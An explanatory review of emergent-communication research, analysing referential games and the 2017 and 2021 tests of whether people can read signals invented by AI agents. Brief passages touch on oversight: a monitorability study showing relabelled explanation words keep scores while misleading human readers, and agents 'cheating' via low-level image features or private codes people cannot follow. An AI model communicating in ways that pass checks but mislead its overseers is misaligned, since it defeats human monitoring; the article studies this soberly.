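# Testing whether people can understand signals invented by AI agents: two-image selection tests and their limits

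## Learned signals and the question of whether people can read them

Emergent communication is a branch of AI research that studies signals software agents develop while learning to solve a task together. The agents start with arbitrary symbols or other means of signalling, such as drawings or vectors (lists of numbers), and learn how to use them during training. An emergent signal is any symbol, vector, drawing or word whose use developed in this way rather than being set by a designer.

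Since the early days of the field, researchers have asked whether people can understand such signals. Some hope for machines that cooperate with people, while Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, warn of practical and ethical problems if agents communicate in ways that people cannot follow. The most direct way to find out whether people understand a signal is to ask them. In a two-image selection test, a participant sees a signal and two images and says which image the signal refers to. The test copies the game in which the agents learned the signal.

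### One round of the game

In a referential game, a sender sees a target image and sends a signal, and a receiver must pick the target from several images. The game descends from the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, built a version in which two neural networks play with real photographs.

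In each round of their game, the program draws two photographs at random, say of a cow and a rifle, and marks the cow as the target. The rifle is the distractor, which *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) likens to a wrong answer on a multiple-choice test. The sender receives both photographs, always with the target first, and sends one token from a fixed set of 10 or 100. The receiver gets the token and the same two photographs in random order, then chooses a photograph. Both networks earn 1 point if it chooses the cow and 0 if it chooses the rifle. The training procedure then adjusts the connections inside each network to make choices that earned a point more likely.

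The photographs show 463 everyday concepts, with 100 photographs of each. A pretrained image-recognition network turns each photograph into a vector, and the two players receive only these vectors. In one of the other versions of the game, by Dessì and colleagues, the sender gets only the target and the receiver must find it among 128 images.

At the start, the tokens have no meaning. The sender is as likely to use token 17 for a cow as for a rifle, and the receiver picks the right image half the time by chance. Rewards for some of these chance successes lead both networks to use a token in the same way, and a convention forms over thousands of rounds. Only success is rewarded, whether or not the tokens match concepts such as "cow", correspond to English words or make sense to people. Swapping tokens 17 and 42 inside both networks would not change their score.

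A recent tool for inspecting language models has the same limitation. In this tool, one model describes another model's internal activity in English, and a third model reconstructs the activity from the description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proved that consistently relabelling the words leaves every reconstruction score unchanged, provided the reconstructing model undoes the relabelling. A person who read the relabelled words in their ordinary sense would form false beliefs.

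### What success between agents leaves open

Lazaridou and colleagues tried eight combinations of sender design, image format and vocabulary size, and in all eight the agents succeeded in 99 or 100% of test rounds. This success does not by itself show that the tokens had come to stand for kinds of things, because in four of the eight combinations the sender used only two tokens for all 463 concepts. On inspection, these two tokens seemed to roughly separate living from non-living things.

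A split between "living" and "not living" cannot be the whole code. If each token stood for one of these classes, and each class contained half of the photographs, two photographs drawn at random would belong to the same class half of the time. In those rounds the receiver would have to guess, and would be right half of the time. Overall success would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, and no other fixed split into two classes does better. With K equally common classes the limit is 1 − 1/(2K), or 95% for ten classes, but the senders with ten tokens scored 100%.

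So these senders must have compared the two photographs at least some of the time, using a rule more like "token A if the target is the darker of the two". Under such a rule, the same brown cow gets token A beside a swan and token B beside a black rifle, so no dictionary entry for either token would help a reader.

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, examined what the agents were using. They rebuilt the sender and receiver, gave them 100 tokens and the same 463 concepts, and repeated the training from 100 random starting points for each of two versions of the game. In one, both players get the same two photographs. In the other, they get different photographs of the same two concepts, so the sender has one cow and the receiver another. Lazaridou and colleagues had designed this second version to push agents towards concepts.

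Then came the noise. In place of the vectors that the image-recognition network computes from photographs, Bouchacourt and Baroni fed the trained agents vectors of random numbers, which depict nothing. Agents that relied on recognising cows and rifles should have dropped to 50%. They did not:

| Agents trained on | Tested on the same photographs | Tested on different photographs of the same concepts | Tested on noise |
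| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs of the same concepts | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The agents in the bottom row did slightly better on noise than in the very game in which they had learned their code.

Success on noise does not quite prove that the tokens had nothing to do with objects, because a sender that compared photographs on some animal-like quality would also get two different numbers from two random vectors and could signal which was larger. The agents' internal representations are stronger evidence that they did not sort things in a way people would recognise. Bouchacourt and Baroni computed how similar each pair of test images was inside the sender, inside the receiver and in the original vectors. In the game with identical photographs, the similarities inside the sender and receiver correlated almost perfectly with each other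 (0.98) but only weakly with those in the original vectors (0.33). Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the original vectors but −0.27 inside the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94.

Another check in the same paper provides weaker evidence. Swapping the target and distractor changed the sender's preferred token in more than 99% of 1,000 noise pairs, and Bouchacourt and Baroni took this as a sign that the sender compares its two inputs. But any working code has to change its token after a swap, because the token is the receiver's only information about which image is the target. Replacing the distractor while keeping the target would have been a better test of whether the sender compares the two.

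Later agents did better on the noise check, where the desired result is chance performance. Dessì and colleagues found that agents trained with both players seeing identical images still picked the right noise image out of 128 in 43% or 85% of rounds, depending on whether the players shared a visual network. When random cropping, recolouring and blurring gave the players slightly different versions of each image during training, success on noise fell to chance (0.8%). Success on real photographs also fell, from above 90% to about 82%. *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues, 2023) also reports chance performance on noise, for agents that send vectors instead of tokens.

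The 2018 result therefore does not necessarily hold for all agents, but it does show that success on the test is not enough to establish that the tokens have meaning. Later experiments by Dessì and colleagues give a second reason not to infer meaning from success. The pair of agents with the highest score on familiar kinds of photographs, 93%, was also the one whose tokens had no significant association with object categories. Dessì and colleagues also state explicitly that passing the noise check does not show that tokens stand for things people would recognise.

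### Measures that do without people

Most researchers have looked for meaning with automatic measures such as purity and topographic similarity. Purity groups objects by the token the sender uses most often for them, then gives the share of objects that belong to their group's most common category. Topographic similarity measures whether similar objects get similar messages. Neither measure tests whether people can understand the messages. Purity also depends on categories defined beforehand, a limitation that the survey *Emergent Language* (2024) points out.

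Relying on ready-made categories can miss classes that people would understand. In experiments by Dessì and colleagues, some tokens grouped birds on branches, or objects that glow in the dark. A person might grasp such a class at once, though no label in the dataset matches it. The best purity that Lazaridou and colleagues measured in their basic game was 46%, against 19% for a random assignment of tokens. This is clear evidence of some order in the code, but it doesn't show what a person would understand from it.

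Inspecting the groups of images by eye can mislead, because people readily find patterns where there are none. To guard against this, Mahaut and colleagues had one author sort 30 sets of images without knowing their origin, and the author's accuracy was well above chance. This suggests that the patterns in the images are real, but the test involved one expert looking at sets of ten pictures, which is much easier than receiving a single signal and having to act on it.

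### Putting a person in the receiver's place

The selection test replaces the trained receiver with a person. The participant gets a signal that the sender produced for a target image, then chooses between the target and a distractor. Human accuracy is the share of trials on which people choose the target. Chance level, the accuracy expected from guessing, is 50% with two images and 10% with ten. Lazaridou and colleagues presented such a test in 2017, using English words to stand for the tokens. A 2021 test showed people signals without words.

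Readers can take a figure for human accuracy as the answer to any of three questions about understanding, and the answers to those questions may differ.

The test directly measures whether a stranger can guess what a signal refers to, which depends on how closely the signal resembles something the participant already knows. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026), the sender was GPT-4o, a model already trained on English. Limited to one word per image, it coined *Surfdog* and *Laptopcat* for some images and *Varok* and *Zylo* for others. A stranger can draw on the English words in *Surfdog* but can do little more than guess at *Zylo* or a bare "token 17", even if the sender used token 17 for animals every time. An accuracy of 50% would therefore mean that the signal is not transparent, but not that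 the code lacks order.

Testing whether a person could learn the code requires teaching it to them, and a participant who sees each signal once, without feedback, is not being taught. The trained receiver had thousands of rounds to learn it. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) describes a learning experiment in which participants first studied 15 pairs of made-up words and meanings, through exposure, guessing and labelling, and then used the words in a referential game. At the end they labelled 27 meanings, 12 of them new. The words started as random strings, not signals produced by trained agents, but the same procedure would work for an emergent code.

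There is some reason to expect people to do poorly at reading learned signals. Galke, Ram and Raviv (2022) report in *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* that adults learn an artificial language better and faster when parts of a message stand for parts of its meaning, whereas neural networks can handle new cases without such structure. How easily machines learn a code is also a poor guide to whether people can read it. Mahaut and colleagues found that a new network could learn an existing code quickly, reaching at least 90% accuracy with the longer of their two message formats.

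A person who learned a code might also have little use for it elsewhere, because training a new sender and receiver from scratch usually produces a different code. In experiments by Mahaut and colleagues, messages from two separately trained senders about the same photograph differed about as much as one sender's messages about different photographs.

A person who knows what a signal means knows which images the agents use it for and which they do not, and a choice between one target and one distractor tests very little of that. Denamganaï gives the example of a message that might mean "blue" or "blue circle", which a game with a single target cannot distinguish. Suppose the agents use a signal for anything blue, and a participant thinks it means a blue circle. Shown a blue circle and a red square, the participant chooses correctly, and the choice counts towards human accuracy. It would take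 a blue square beside a red circle to begin to expose the mistake.

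## The 2017 test of signals shown as English words

In the last experiment of their 2017 conference paper, Lazaridou and colleagues put people in the receiver's place. Participants saw an English word and two images, and picked the image that went better with the word. The words came from the sender's training, which included labeling photographs as well as playing the game, so each of its 100 tokens had an English word attached.

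The idea grew out of a pilot study by Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni (2016), *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning*. In that study, a sender with two tokens solved a similar game by comparing low-level features of the images. The researchers called this "cheating" but granted that it was the best strategy with so few tokens. To keep agents from drifting into a private language, they proposed combining the game with learning from human examples, much as the Go program AlphaGo had learned both from human games and from play.

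### How the tokens got their words

In the 2017 version, the sender spent about half of its training rounds on the game and half on labelling. In a labelling round, it received a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection sorted by object, and had to choose the correct label from 100 object names. In a game round, it sent one of 100 tokens to the receiver as before. Both tasks used the same layer of the sender's network to re-encode photographs. Lazaridou and colleagues hoped this would lead the sender to use the token for an object's name when that object was the target, though the game did not reward this.

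They first tried the method on the photographs of 463 concepts from their earlier experiments. The agents reached full success after 10,000 training trials, half of them game rounds. The sender used 88 of its tokens, more than in any earlier experiment, and purity rose to 70%, compared with 33% for a random assignment of tokens. In 632 test pairs, the target was an object with one of the 100 names. The sender sent the matching token in 47% of these pairs, compared with 1% expected by chance.

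The words carried over only partly into the game. In 53% of these pairs, the sender had an exact word for the target but sent a different one.

The sender in the survey had the same labelling lessons as before, but the agents had played the game with images from a different dataset, which Kazemzadeh, Ordonez and colleagues, in *ReferItGame*, had collected through a game for two people. One player saw a photograph with an outlined object and typed a description such as "man in red shirt on horse", and the other had to click on the object. The dataset covers 96,654 objects in almost 20,000 photographs, including a lot of background such as sky, ground, rock, grass and ocean. In the slides for their talk, Lazaridou and colleagues said the key point of the experiment was that the labelling and the game used different images and different concepts. They wanted to know whether people could follow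 the words when the sender applied them to things outside its lessons.

The researchers made 10,000 pairs by drawing two outlined regions at random, one as the target and one as the distractor. The agents reached perfect communication after 15,000 trials, and the sender used each of the 100 tokens at least once.

### The survey

For each token, Lazaridou and colleagues randomly drew three image pairs for which the sender had sent that token and the trained receiver had picked the target. Two tokens had only two such pairs, so there were 98 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 298 pairs in all. They then replaced each token with its English word and posted the pairs on CrowdFlower, a platform that gave small tasks to online workers.

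Each participant saw the two images and the word, and picked the image that seemed "most related to the word". Each pair got 10 ratings, so the survey collected 2,980 choices. The paper does not give the number of participants or mention whether the survey used the platform's screening method. According to DialPort's *Crowdflower*, that method hid questions with known answers among the real ones and threw out the work of people who failed them.

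Participants chose the target in 68% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

Lazaridou and colleagues supported this with a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicted which image a participant chose from which image was the target. They included random effects to account for differences between participants and between words. The estimated link between target and choice was 16.75 standard errors from zero (z = 16.75, p < 0.0001).

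That rules out guessing, but the z is this large in large part because there were so many answers. With 2,980 independent answers, even an accuracy of 55% would be more than five standard errors above chance. The answers were not fully independent either, since a misleading word can mislead all ten people who see it. But even if each pair counted as a single answer, 68% of 298 would still be about six standard errors above 50%, so people did get something from the words. All of the words came from one trained sender, though, so the regression doesn't show how a second training run would have done.

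### Dolphins, fences and words that did not fit

The paper gives two examples of success. In one, the target was a stretch of sea and the sender's word was *dolphin*. All 10 participants chose the sea. In the other, the target was a patch of land and the word was *fence*, and 8 of 10 chose correctly. Both scores are above the average of 6.8 correct answers out of 10 per pair. Lazaridou and colleagues do not report how scores varied across pairs, so that average could come from pairs that nearly all scored six or seven, or from a mixture of pairs that everyone got right and pairs whose word led most people to choose the distractor.

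They describe the link between *dolphin* and the sea as "metonymic". Metonymy is using a word for something closely connected with what it normally names, as when "the crown" stands for the monarchy. They also checked the descriptions that ReferItGame players had typed, and found any of the 100 words in the descriptions for only 25 of the 298 pairs (8%). They concluded that in the large majority of cases the sender's word could at best refer to the target indirectly.

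The 8% probably underestimates how often a fitting word was available. Kazemzadeh and colleagues collected two or more descriptions for only 10,304 of their objects, so about nine objects in ten have just one, and people vary in what they call things. Players usually called a street a "road" but sometimes "ground" or "roadway", so a region that a player called "road" would count as a miss even if *street* were one of the 100 words. Even if the true share were several times 8%, most pairs would still lack an exact word.

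Literal naming also cannot explain much of the human accuracy. Even if participants got all 10 ratings right on each of those 25 pairs, they would still have scored 65% on the other 273.

It is less clear that the sender was doing anything like metonymy. Photographs of dolphins usually contain a lot of water, so a network trained to label them "dolphin" may well give the same label to water without a dolphin. The label *fence* for a patch of land could have the same explanation. On this account, the sender mislabelled the image, and participants made sense of the label because they knew that dolphins live in water.

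### What the English words contributed

People are good at this kind of repair. Shen, Hofer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Models of Associative Meaning*, studied it with a simplified version of Codenames, a board game in which a one-word clue has to point to several other words. In their first experiment, listeners saw five nouns and an adjective, and picked the two nouns that the adjective most likely referred to. The best predictor of their choices was how often the adjective and the noun occur next to each other in print. A model using only these counts matched the listeners' most common answer in 42% of cases, compared with 10% by chance. Models using similarity of word use or a database of common-sense relations matched it in 25% and 21% of cases, respectively.

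A participant in the 2017 survey could succeed in much the same way. Someone shown the word *dolphin* with a picture of the sea and a picture of a wall could choose the sea just by knowing that dolphins live there, even if they would never call the sea "dolphin". They didn't need to know anything about the sender's code, or even that there was a sender. The question encouraged this by asking which picture was most *related* to the word, not which one the sender was pointing to.

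A later experiment suggests how well people would do without English words. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained several senders on a two-image game with cartoon scenes. One sender learned from the game alone and composed its messages from 100 tokens with no link to English. On a set of difficult pairs, its trained receiver found the target in 98% of rounds, while people found it in 50%, which is chance. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017) also concludes that most languages invented by agents work for the agents but are not interpretable. That conclusion does not contradict the 68%, because it concerns agents that learned without human supervision.

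The 2017 result is about how a sender extends words that a designer gave it. This is a legitimate test that could have come out at 50%, because a familiar sign does not guarantee a familiar use. *A Heart Means Recursion* (Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from much more capable models. After the researchers added a picture of a red heart to a simple programming problem, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 switched from never using recursion (a procedure that calls itself) to always using it, an effect few people would guess from a heart. When they asked the two models directly whether each of 288 symbols meant recursion, the answers correlated only weakly with the symbols' actual effect (0.22 and 0.31).

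### Which games the survey sampled

Lazaridou and colleagues showed people only pairs on which the trained receiver had succeeded. Such a filter generally inflates human accuracy because it removes the cases where the sender's token was so poor that even the receiver chose the wrong image. People would probably have struggled with those cases too.

Removing lost games must have had a tiny effect in this survey, because the agents had reached perfect communication and lost few games. Suppose the receiver had won 99% of its games and people would have guessed at random on the rest. Including the lost games would then lower human accuracy from 68% to 67.8%. The filter would matter a good deal more for less successful agents. If the receiver had won only 80% of its games, including the lost ones would lower human accuracy to about 64%.

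The filter also does not pick out games in which the sender used its word in the ordinary sense. In one example from the 2020 experiments, the sender's message was in good English, *Mike has a hat*, but it was true of both images. The trained receiver still chose correctly, while people had to guess. Because the two networks had learned together, the sentence had apparently acquired some extra meaning between them, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the image was darker.

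Drawing three pairs for each word probably matters more than the filter. It gives words the sender hardly ever used the same weight as words it used all the time, so the 68% is an average over words, not over rounds of the game. If the sender used ten of its words in 80% of rounds, and people scored 60% on those ten and 69% on the other ninety, the survey would report 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 69 ≈ 68%. A person who replaced the receiver in the actual game would score 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 69 ≈ 62%. If people did better on common words than on rare ones, the survey would instead understate their success in the game. The paper doesn't report how often the sender used each word on these images, so readers can't correct for this.

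The distractors may also have made the task easier. In the 2016 pilot, Lazaridou and colleagues took the target and distractor from the same photograph. Two regions drawn at random from the whole dataset will nearly always come from different photographs, so a word that describes only the general setting may be enough to identify the target.

### The best word available

Whether 68% is a good score depends on how well anyone could have done with the same 100 words. If the list has nothing better than *dolphin* for the sea and *fence* for a field, a person in the sender's place would sometimes fail too. The sender was close to the ceiling if the best possible choice of words would have given 72%, but well below it if that choice would have given 95%. Lazaridou and colleagues did not measure this. A simple test would have been to show some people the target, the distractor and the 100 words,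 ask them to choose a word, and show that word to other people.

The 2020 study did include a comparison with human senders. A person had to choose one of the existing captions of the target, without writing anything new, and another person had to find the target. The study also compared different ways of training the sender. These are the results on the difficult pairs:

| Source of the message | Accuracy of the receiver trained with the sender | Human accuracy |
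| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender trained on the game only | 98% | 50% |
| Sender trained on captions only | 77–78% | 77–78% |
| Sender trained on both at once | 90–94% | 69–71% |
| Person choosing a caption without seeing the distractor | – | 81% |
| Person choosing a caption with the distractor in view | – | 97% |

The 97% ceiling comes from human senders who could see the distractor, and it rests on only 50 rounds. The ceiling was surely lower in the 2017 survey, because most of its targets had no fitting word among the 100, whereas the captions were whole sentences that people had written about the target.

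Training on both tasks at once is the closest match to the 2017 method, and the human accuracy is almost the same. But people did better with a sender that had only learned to write captions. Adding the game raised the trained receiver's accuracy by at least 12 points and lowered people's accuracy by six to nine. With about 400 human answers per sender, the drop in human accuracy is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. Lazaridou and colleagues avoided the drop by leaving the caption-writing network unchanged and using the game only to train a selector that picked one of 20 candidate captions. Human accuracy was then between 78% and 86%.

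The 2017 survey has no such comparison. A sender trained only to label photographs, giving its best guess for each target, might have scored 60%, 68% or 75% with the same participants. A score of 75% would mean that the game had made the words harder for people to follow. If that sender also answered "dolphin" for the stretch of sea, whatever the distractor, there would be no reason to credit the game-trained sender with metonymy.

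### A modest claim and its retelling

Lazaridou and colleagues called their result "far from perfect" and concluded that labelling lessons on a separate set of images provide "some grounding for communication with humans". They found the participants' flexibility encouraging, and suggested that a "noisy but shared common ground" might be enough for basic communication between people and agents. The survey supports these modest conclusions. Participants chose the right image 68% of the time, clearly above the 50% expected from guessing, which shows that words learned on one set of images remain partly readable on another, where most of them do not literally apply.

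Two of the three authors, Lazaridou and Baroni, later described the result more strongly in their 2020 review of the field, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*. They wrote that the agents' words were "generally interpretable by humans", even for categories outside the labelling lessons, and repeated the dolphin example without the 68% figure. "Generally" is a generous description of a test in which people chose correctly 68% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

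## The 2021 test of signals shown without words

Participants in the 2017 survey could use what they knew about dolphins and fences. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, removed that help by showing people a signal as an unlabelled dot on a map of other signals and asking which of two images it referred to. Across five training runs, participants chose the target 70% of the time, close to the 68% in the 2017 survey, but they had to do so by comparing positions on the map.

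### Tokens as points in a space

Agents usually send tokens as one-hot vectors, which are lists of numbers with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. With three tokens, the lists are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). However many tokens there are, the distance between any two is √2. Suppose a newcomer has learned that one token means "cat", another "dog" and a third "truck". A fourth token is as far from "cat" as it is from "truck", so the newcomer can't tell from its vector whether it means "horse" or "ship".

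The newcomer can't rely on the agents' habits either, because separately trained pairs usually settle on different codes. In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) addressed this by making messages require different amounts of energy and making some meanings more common than others. Separately trained agents could then infer that a low-energy message probably stood for a common meaning.

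Tucker and colleagues used distance as the clue instead. Their sender still has a fixed set of tokens, but each token is a point whose coordinates are stored in a table. The sender's network scores the tokens and picks one, and the program sends that token's coordinates to the receiver. Training adjusts the coordinates along with the rest of the network. The idea comes from language processing, where programs store words as points and words with similar meanings end up near one another. If the tokens for "cat", "dog" and "deer" lie together and those for "truck" and "car" lie elsewhere, a newcomer can make a reasonable guess about a token it has never seen.

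Tokens that can move don't necessarily settle into a useful order, but one of the simpler games in the same paper shows that noise can push them into one. A speaker had to guide a listener to one of nine landmarks, which stood in three clusters, and stopping at a landmark near the right one was penalized less than stopping at a distant one. When the researchers added random noise to the messages, the tokens for landmarks in the same cluster moved together and the three groups moved apart. The listener then mixed up neighbouring landmarks more often but went to the wrong cluster less often. With noise, the median reward was −100, against −132 for agents with one-hot tokens (closer to zero is better). Without noise, the two kinds of agents did almost equally well, at −65 and −66.

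### Training on animals and vehicles

For the test with people, the agents played a referential game with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Six of the classes are animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse) and four are vehicles (plane, car, ship and truck). The sender saw only the target and sent a token, which was now a point in two dimensions. The distractor always came from another class. The agents received each photograph as ten numbers, which the researchers had extracted from a network trained to recognise the ten classes.

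Noise again shifted each point before it reached the receiver. The tokens had to stay inside a square with sides of length 1, where even the best spacing of ten tokens leaves the closest ones about 0.42 apart. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 along each axis, a message would land nearer to a particular neighbour at that distance than to its own token about 15% of the time. The agents therefore couldn't avoid all mix-ups, but training could change which tokens lay side by side.

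The rewards penalized some mistakes much less than others. A correct choice earned 1 point. Choosing the wrong animal for an animal target, or the wrong vehicle for a vehicle target, earned 0.75. Confusing an animal with a vehicle earned nothing.

This strongly favoured the broad division between animals and vehicles. The ten classes form 45 pairs, of which 24 combine an animal with a vehicle and 21 stay within one group. Agents that signalled only "animal" or "vehicle" would always be right on the 24 mixed pairs and right half the time on the other 21, so they would win 77% of rounds. Because each mistake would lose them little reward, their average reward would still be 0.94 out of a possible 1.

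Agents often fail to develop a working code from rewards alone, so Tucker and colleagues also gave the sender direct lessons in which token to use for each class. The lessons might teach the sender to use token 3 for cats, for example, but not where token 3 should lie. Human categories influenced the code through the lessons, the image-naming network and the rewards, but the tokens' coordinates were learned during training.

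An ordinary referential game might well not have produced such a layout. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) proved in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* that a code can be an optimal solution to the game even if the images that share a message have nothing in common. The receiver sees the candidates and only has to match one of them to the message, so even randomly assigned messages can work. A game in which the receiver has to rebuild the image from the message does push similar images towards the same message, because the penalty grows with the distance between the rebuilt image and the original. The graded rewards used in 2021 add some of this pressure to the referential game, because a near miss loses less reward than a bad one.

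The direct evidence on which ingredient mattered is weaker. In a related experiment, trained receivers had to interpret English names for two classes they had never seen, and Tucker and colleagues removed the noise, the graded rewards or both. Accuracy was 58% with both ingredients, 55% without the noise, 53% without the graded rewards and 53% without either, each with a standard error of about one point. These results fit the explanation, but the researchers had fixed the tokens' positions in advance, so the experiment can't show what moves tokens into place. They did not repeat the comparison with people.

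### One trial with the map

Suppose the classes held back for a trial are horse and ship. The participant sees a square map with eight blue dots, labelled bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, plane, car and truck, and one unlabelled red dot. Beside the map are a photograph of a horse and one of a ship. The participant reads that the red dot is the message and the blue dots give context, then chooses the image the red dot "most likely refers to". If the red dot lies among the cat, the deer and the dog, the sensible answer is the horse.

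To label the tokens, the researchers ran the trained sender for 1,000 rounds and noted which token it used most often for each class. The agents had trained on all ten classes, including the two held back, so the red token was new to the participant but not to the agents. The test is wordless only for the red dot, since the participant has English labels for eight of the ten tokens.

People tend to assume that nearby dots have similar meanings, even though the instructions didn't say so. In *Testing the First Law of Cognitive Geography on Point-Display Spatializations*, Montello, Fabrikant and colleagues (2003) showed 44 students displays of dots that stood for documents. They asked whether document A was more similar to document 1 or to document 2, without telling the students how to judge. Of the 44 students, 37 tended to rate closer dots as more similar, though the average correlation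 was a moderate 0.43. Visible clusters also affected the ratings. In one display, documents 1 and 2 were equally far from A, but students rated document 2, which was in the same cluster as A, as clearly more similar.

A map with animals clustered in one place and vehicles in another is therefore close to ideal for an untrained reader. Participants still relied on their own habit of assuming that things placed close together are alike, which happened to match how these agents had learned to arrange their tokens.

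### Accuracy in each training run

Tucker and colleagues trained five pairs of agents from scratch and made maps from each. For comparison, they also made a map without agents. Its points came from a language model related to BERT, which turns phrases such as "Pick the cat" into long lists of numbers, and they compressed those lists to two dimensions. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and each group saw maps from only one source.

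| Source of the map | Answers | Workers | Human accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training run 1 | 294 | 36 | 49.32% |
| Training run 2 | 301 | 47 | 76.08% |
| Training run 3 | 296 | 39 | 70.27% |
| Training run 4 | 300 | 38 | 79.00% |
| Training run 5 | 305 | 38 | 74.10% |
| Language model | 597 | 55 | 65.83% |

After the researchers dropped tasks that took an extremely short or long time, 2,093 answers from 253 workers remained. The 70% in the paper's main text combines all five training runs. Without the first run, the figure is 75%.

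The first run failed before any participant saw it. Its agents never reached a high reward in training, and their tokens for animals and vehicles had not separated. Tucker and colleagues attributed this to the general instability of reinforcement learning (training by reward) with several agents rather than to their own technique. They may be right, but someone who used the method once could still have ended up with a map nobody could read. Whether the lead over the language-model map is statistically convincing also depends on whether this run is counted.

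The failed run, run 1, is useful as an accidental control. Its participants had the same instructions, the same kind of map with eight labelled dots, and photographs from the same collection, yet they scored at chance. If some quirk of the photographs or the page layout had helped people in the other runs, it should have helped in run 1 too. So the arrangement of the tokens probably explains the success of the other four runs. But this is only one run, and its agents had also failed at their own game, so it doesn't show how people would read the tokens of agents that play well but arrange their tokens differently.

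The language-model map is harder to interpret. The language model's full lists contain 768 numbers, and reducing them to two discards most of the detail. Vehicles and animals still formed separate groups on the compressed map, but nobody had arranged it for this task, whereas the agents had trained under rewards that favoured the division the test used. A higher score for the agents' maps is therefore expected, so the 65.83% score for the language-model map does not measure how well people do with real word meanings or show that the agents' tokens are clearer than English.

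Like the 2017 survey, the experiment didn't measure a ceiling, which here would be people's accuracy with a map that another person had drawn to be clear. Tucker and colleagues could have adapted such a map from their experiments on receivers, for which they placed the ten classes by hand in three dimensions, with the vehicles in one region and the animals in another. They didn't show people a version of this layout.

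A ceiling would help to explain why even the successful runs stopped at about 75%. If a map has two clean groups and the red dot sits inside one of them, nearly everyone who understands the task should get it right. The score would be 75% if half of the answers came from people who read the map perfectly and half from people who guessed, or if everyone read the map properly but the red dot lay ambiguously between the groups for half of the pairs. Blurry photographs are a less likely explanation. Workers who described the same kind of photographs in a separate task sometimes got the animal wrong, calling a horse an ostrich for example, but that mistake would not matter when the alternative is a truck. Accuracy for each of the four pairs of held-back classes would help to distinguish these explanations, but Tucker and colleagues do not report it.

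### The animal-or-vehicle limit

All four pairs consisted of one animal and one vehicle, which sharply limits what a correct answer can show. To choose the right photograph, the participant only has to see whether the red dot is nearer to the animals or to the vehicles. In the example with the horse and the ship, if the program had shown the token for "bird" by mistake, the participant would still have chosen the horse, and the answer would have counted as correct.

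So the result shows that people can often read the broad category from a token's position, but not that they could tell "horse" from "deer". People could have scored just as well if the agents had used a much cruder code that placed the six animal tokens at random in one corner and the four vehicle tokens at random in another.

To test the finer distinction, one would hold back two animals, such as horse and deer. The map would then have labels for four animals and four vehicles, the red dot would lie somewhere among the animals, and both photographs would fit. To choose between them, the participant would need a finer order within the group that seemed natural, for instance one that put the horse token closer to "dog" than the deer token. The agents had no incentive to create such an order, because confusing a horse with a deer lowered their reward as much as confusing a horse with a frog.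 Some order might still arise from the image features, since photographs of hoofed animals on grass look alike. But if this only put horse and deer next to each other, it wouldn't help a participant who had no label for either.

My expectation would be out of place in a table of results, but the evidence from machines points towards poor performance.

 

In *Zero-Shot Learning Through Cross-Modal Transfer*, Socher, Ganjoo and colleagues (2013) gave a classifier a similar problem with the same ten classes. They trained it to place photographs in a space of word meanings, but withheld two classes from the training. When those classes were cat and truck, it told them apart very well because it could place cats near dogs and trucks near cars. It did little better than guessing when they withheld cat and dog, because none of the remaining eight classes was similar enough to help.

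The receivers in the 2021 paper also relied on the broad category. In the experiment with English names, the two unseen classes were again one animal and one vehicle, and receivers found the target 58% of the time when given the name of its class. When Tucker and colleagues replaced the name with just "animal" or "vehicle", accuracy was 60%, so the specific name apparently didn't help with unseen classes. On classes the receivers knew from training, the same replacement cut accuracy from 93% to 61%.

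The choice of pairs also affects how the 70% compares with other results. The test drew only on the 24 mixed pairs and left out the 21 pairs within a group. If people had scored 70% on mixed pairs and guessed on the rest, they would have scored about 61% on a test that covered all 45 pairs equally.

### Whether people understood a new token

Tucker and colleagues believe their experiment is "the first demonstration of human participants understanding novel tokens". They base this claim on a contrast with the 2017 survey, where the tokens had English labels. In the 2021 experiment, participants had to work out what an unlabelled token meant from its relation to other tokens, and one-hot codes have no such relations.

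This is a fair claim if "understanding" can be partial. Someone who sees an unfamiliar word listed between "zebra" and "giraffe" will guess that it names an animal, and has learned something true about the word even if they couldn't pick out the animal at a zoo. The participants learned about as much from the red dot. The lack of a designer choosing where the tokens would lie also supports the claim, as does the failed run, which shows that success was not guaranteed.

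But people recognised a category that the designers had written into the rewards. The experiment shows that agents can turn a human distinction into a layout that strangers can read, but not that agents would find readable distinctions on their own. The noise experiments by Bouchacourt and Baroni give some reason to doubt that they would.

No participant saw a one-hot map, so the advantage over one-hot codes for people is also an inference. It is a safe inference for this test, because ten equally distant points have no faithful layout in two dimensions. Any map of them would be arbitrary, and people should score 50%. The following year, several of the same researchers tested a separate question, whether a learned layout helps people in actual use.

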